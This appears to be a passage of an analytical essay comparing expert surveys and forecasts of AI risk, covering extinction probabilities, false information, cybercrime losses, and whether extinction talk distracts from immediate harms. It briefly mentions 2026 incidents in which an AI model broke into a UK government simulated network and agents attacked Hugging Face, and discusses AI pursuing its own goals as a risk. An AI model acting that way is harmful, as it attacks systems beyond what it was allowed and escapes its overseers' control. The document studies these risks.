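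Experts also selected themselves within the panel. Between 34 and 163 of them said they knew about each risk, and people tend to study dangers they consider serious. The table above therefore compares the opinions of 71 people who said they knew about false information with those of 125 who said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals. If one group is more easily alarmed, its risk will rank higher for that reason alone.

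The panel also finished before the events of 2026, when an AI model first broke into the UK government's hardest simulated network and agents attacked Hugging Face. Those events might have raised the ratings for cyberattacks and for AI pursuing its own goals. Little happened in the 2026 elections that would have raised the ratings for disinformation.

### Asking about extinction directly

Other surveys have asked about the worst outcomes separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher.

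AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on one, and argues that this agreement makes the result robust. The 10% version asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, while another version asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, since losing control is only one way that AI might cause that outcome. Different people answered the two versions, but the result still looks like the mistake Tversky and Kahneman found in the forecasts about Poland, where extra detail made an event seem more probable.

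The average also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. On the general version of the question, the median was 5% but the mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. The Delphi study reports means, so medians would probably give lower percentages.

Many respondents seem to have been unsure rather than convinced that disaster was coming. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 59% of those who were pessimistic overall still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

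The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more recent and separates two levels of harm. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

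The institute then asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. That would be about 820 million people today, a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

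| Speed of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Nine-tenths of the risk in the rapid world comes after 2030. A survey that looks only five years ahead, like the Delphi study, would therefore miss most of it, even with a better definition of catastrophe. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in 2035 could rate AI pursuing its own goals as a modest risk before 2030 and still consider it the greatest danger of the century.

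These experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some reasoned that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. But the experts were estimating AI's share of the risk, not the counterfactual risk that Shah and Dai argued about.

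The institute's best-known figures on extinction come from a 2022 tournament in which participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

In 2026, superforecasters thought an event with 50 deaths more likely than the experts did, so they are not generally complacent about AI. But they are sceptical that a bad accident would lead to everyone's death. Their record makes that scepticism worth taking seriously, though it comes from questions that were settled within a few years, and no forecaster has a record on human extinction. They also underestimated the pace of AI progress. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, whereas in 2022 superforecasters had expected this in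 2035 and the experts in 2030.

The difference between 3% and 0.38% matters less for the ranking than it seems to, because even the lower figure means 31 million expected deaths among people now alive. The headline numbers are hard to compare mainly because the surveys measure different outcomes.

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, AI pursuing its own goals | More than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | To 2030 | About 17% |
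| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | To 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | 5% to 10% |
| Tournament, 2022, experts | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |

### Concern is not expected harm

False information ranks highest in surveys that ask about concern. The AI Impacts survey listed 11 worrying scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme". Manipulation of public opinion came second, with 79%.

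A percentage like this shows how many people are worried, but not how bad they think the harm would be. Suppose 90 out of 100 researchers consider false information a substantial concern, while 50 consider loss of control an extreme concern and the other 50 consider it a minor one. False information then ranks higher, with 90% against 50%, although half the researchers think loss of control is worse.

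False information was the researchers' top concern in that survey, but multiplying probability by severity can put extinction far ahead. Taken literally, their usual median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths among people now alive. False information would have to be certain to kill that many people to match it.

Respondents may have had good reasons for answering this way. Deepfakes already exist, so concern about them doesn't depend on a forecast. Some respondents may also have chosen 5% because it sounded suitably small, without believing that humanity had a one in twenty chance of dying out. Anyone who believed that would presumably consider it an extreme concern. The contradiction is a reason to distrust both answers as guides to priorities, and especially not to pick whichever one supports a favoured conclusion.

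The two measures also give different rankings within the Delphi study. Overreliance on AI was the experts' eighth most common top concern but ranked 20th out of 24 by average severity. The researchers suggest that people may weigh considerations the scale doesn't fully capture, or react to whatever is most visible outside their own field.

Open questions produce another ranking. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and considers harmful propaganda almost certain might well name propaganda. An open question avoids prompting people to think of extinction,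 but it favours familiar problems because people can only name dangers that occur to them.

Forecasts of actual losses are more useful for ranking direct harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the losses that cybercrime victims will report to the FBI in 2031. The median answer was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At $10 million a life, the $24 billion difference is equivalent to 2,400 deaths. If the worldwide figure were 50 times as high, it would be equivalent to 120,000 deaths a year, or 600,000 over five years. For the same rapid-progress scenario, the experts gave a 1% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030, which implies 8.2 million expected deaths.

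Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of the extra cybercrime. Much of the cyber harm these experts forecast is therefore also harm from persuasion.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think asking about extinction is harmful. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that vague talk of extinction is "a smokescreen" that draws attention from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

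Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance and published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Participants then rated how concerned they were about different risks.

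Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. The samples were large enough that a substantial drop would probably have shown up. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction must mean less fear of fraud. But participants could rate every risk as very concerning, while parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so attention to rogue AI can leave less for bank scams. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing about extinction for years. The critics are mostly worried about what politicians, journalists and funders do, which the experiments did not measure.

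Researchers could better test the critics' claim by having people divide a fixed budget between risks after reading different headlines, or by tracking how spending on immediate harms changes when funding for existential risk increases. In 2025 AI safety funding grew and the American government cut misinformation research, but there is no sign that the government moved that money to work on extinction risks.
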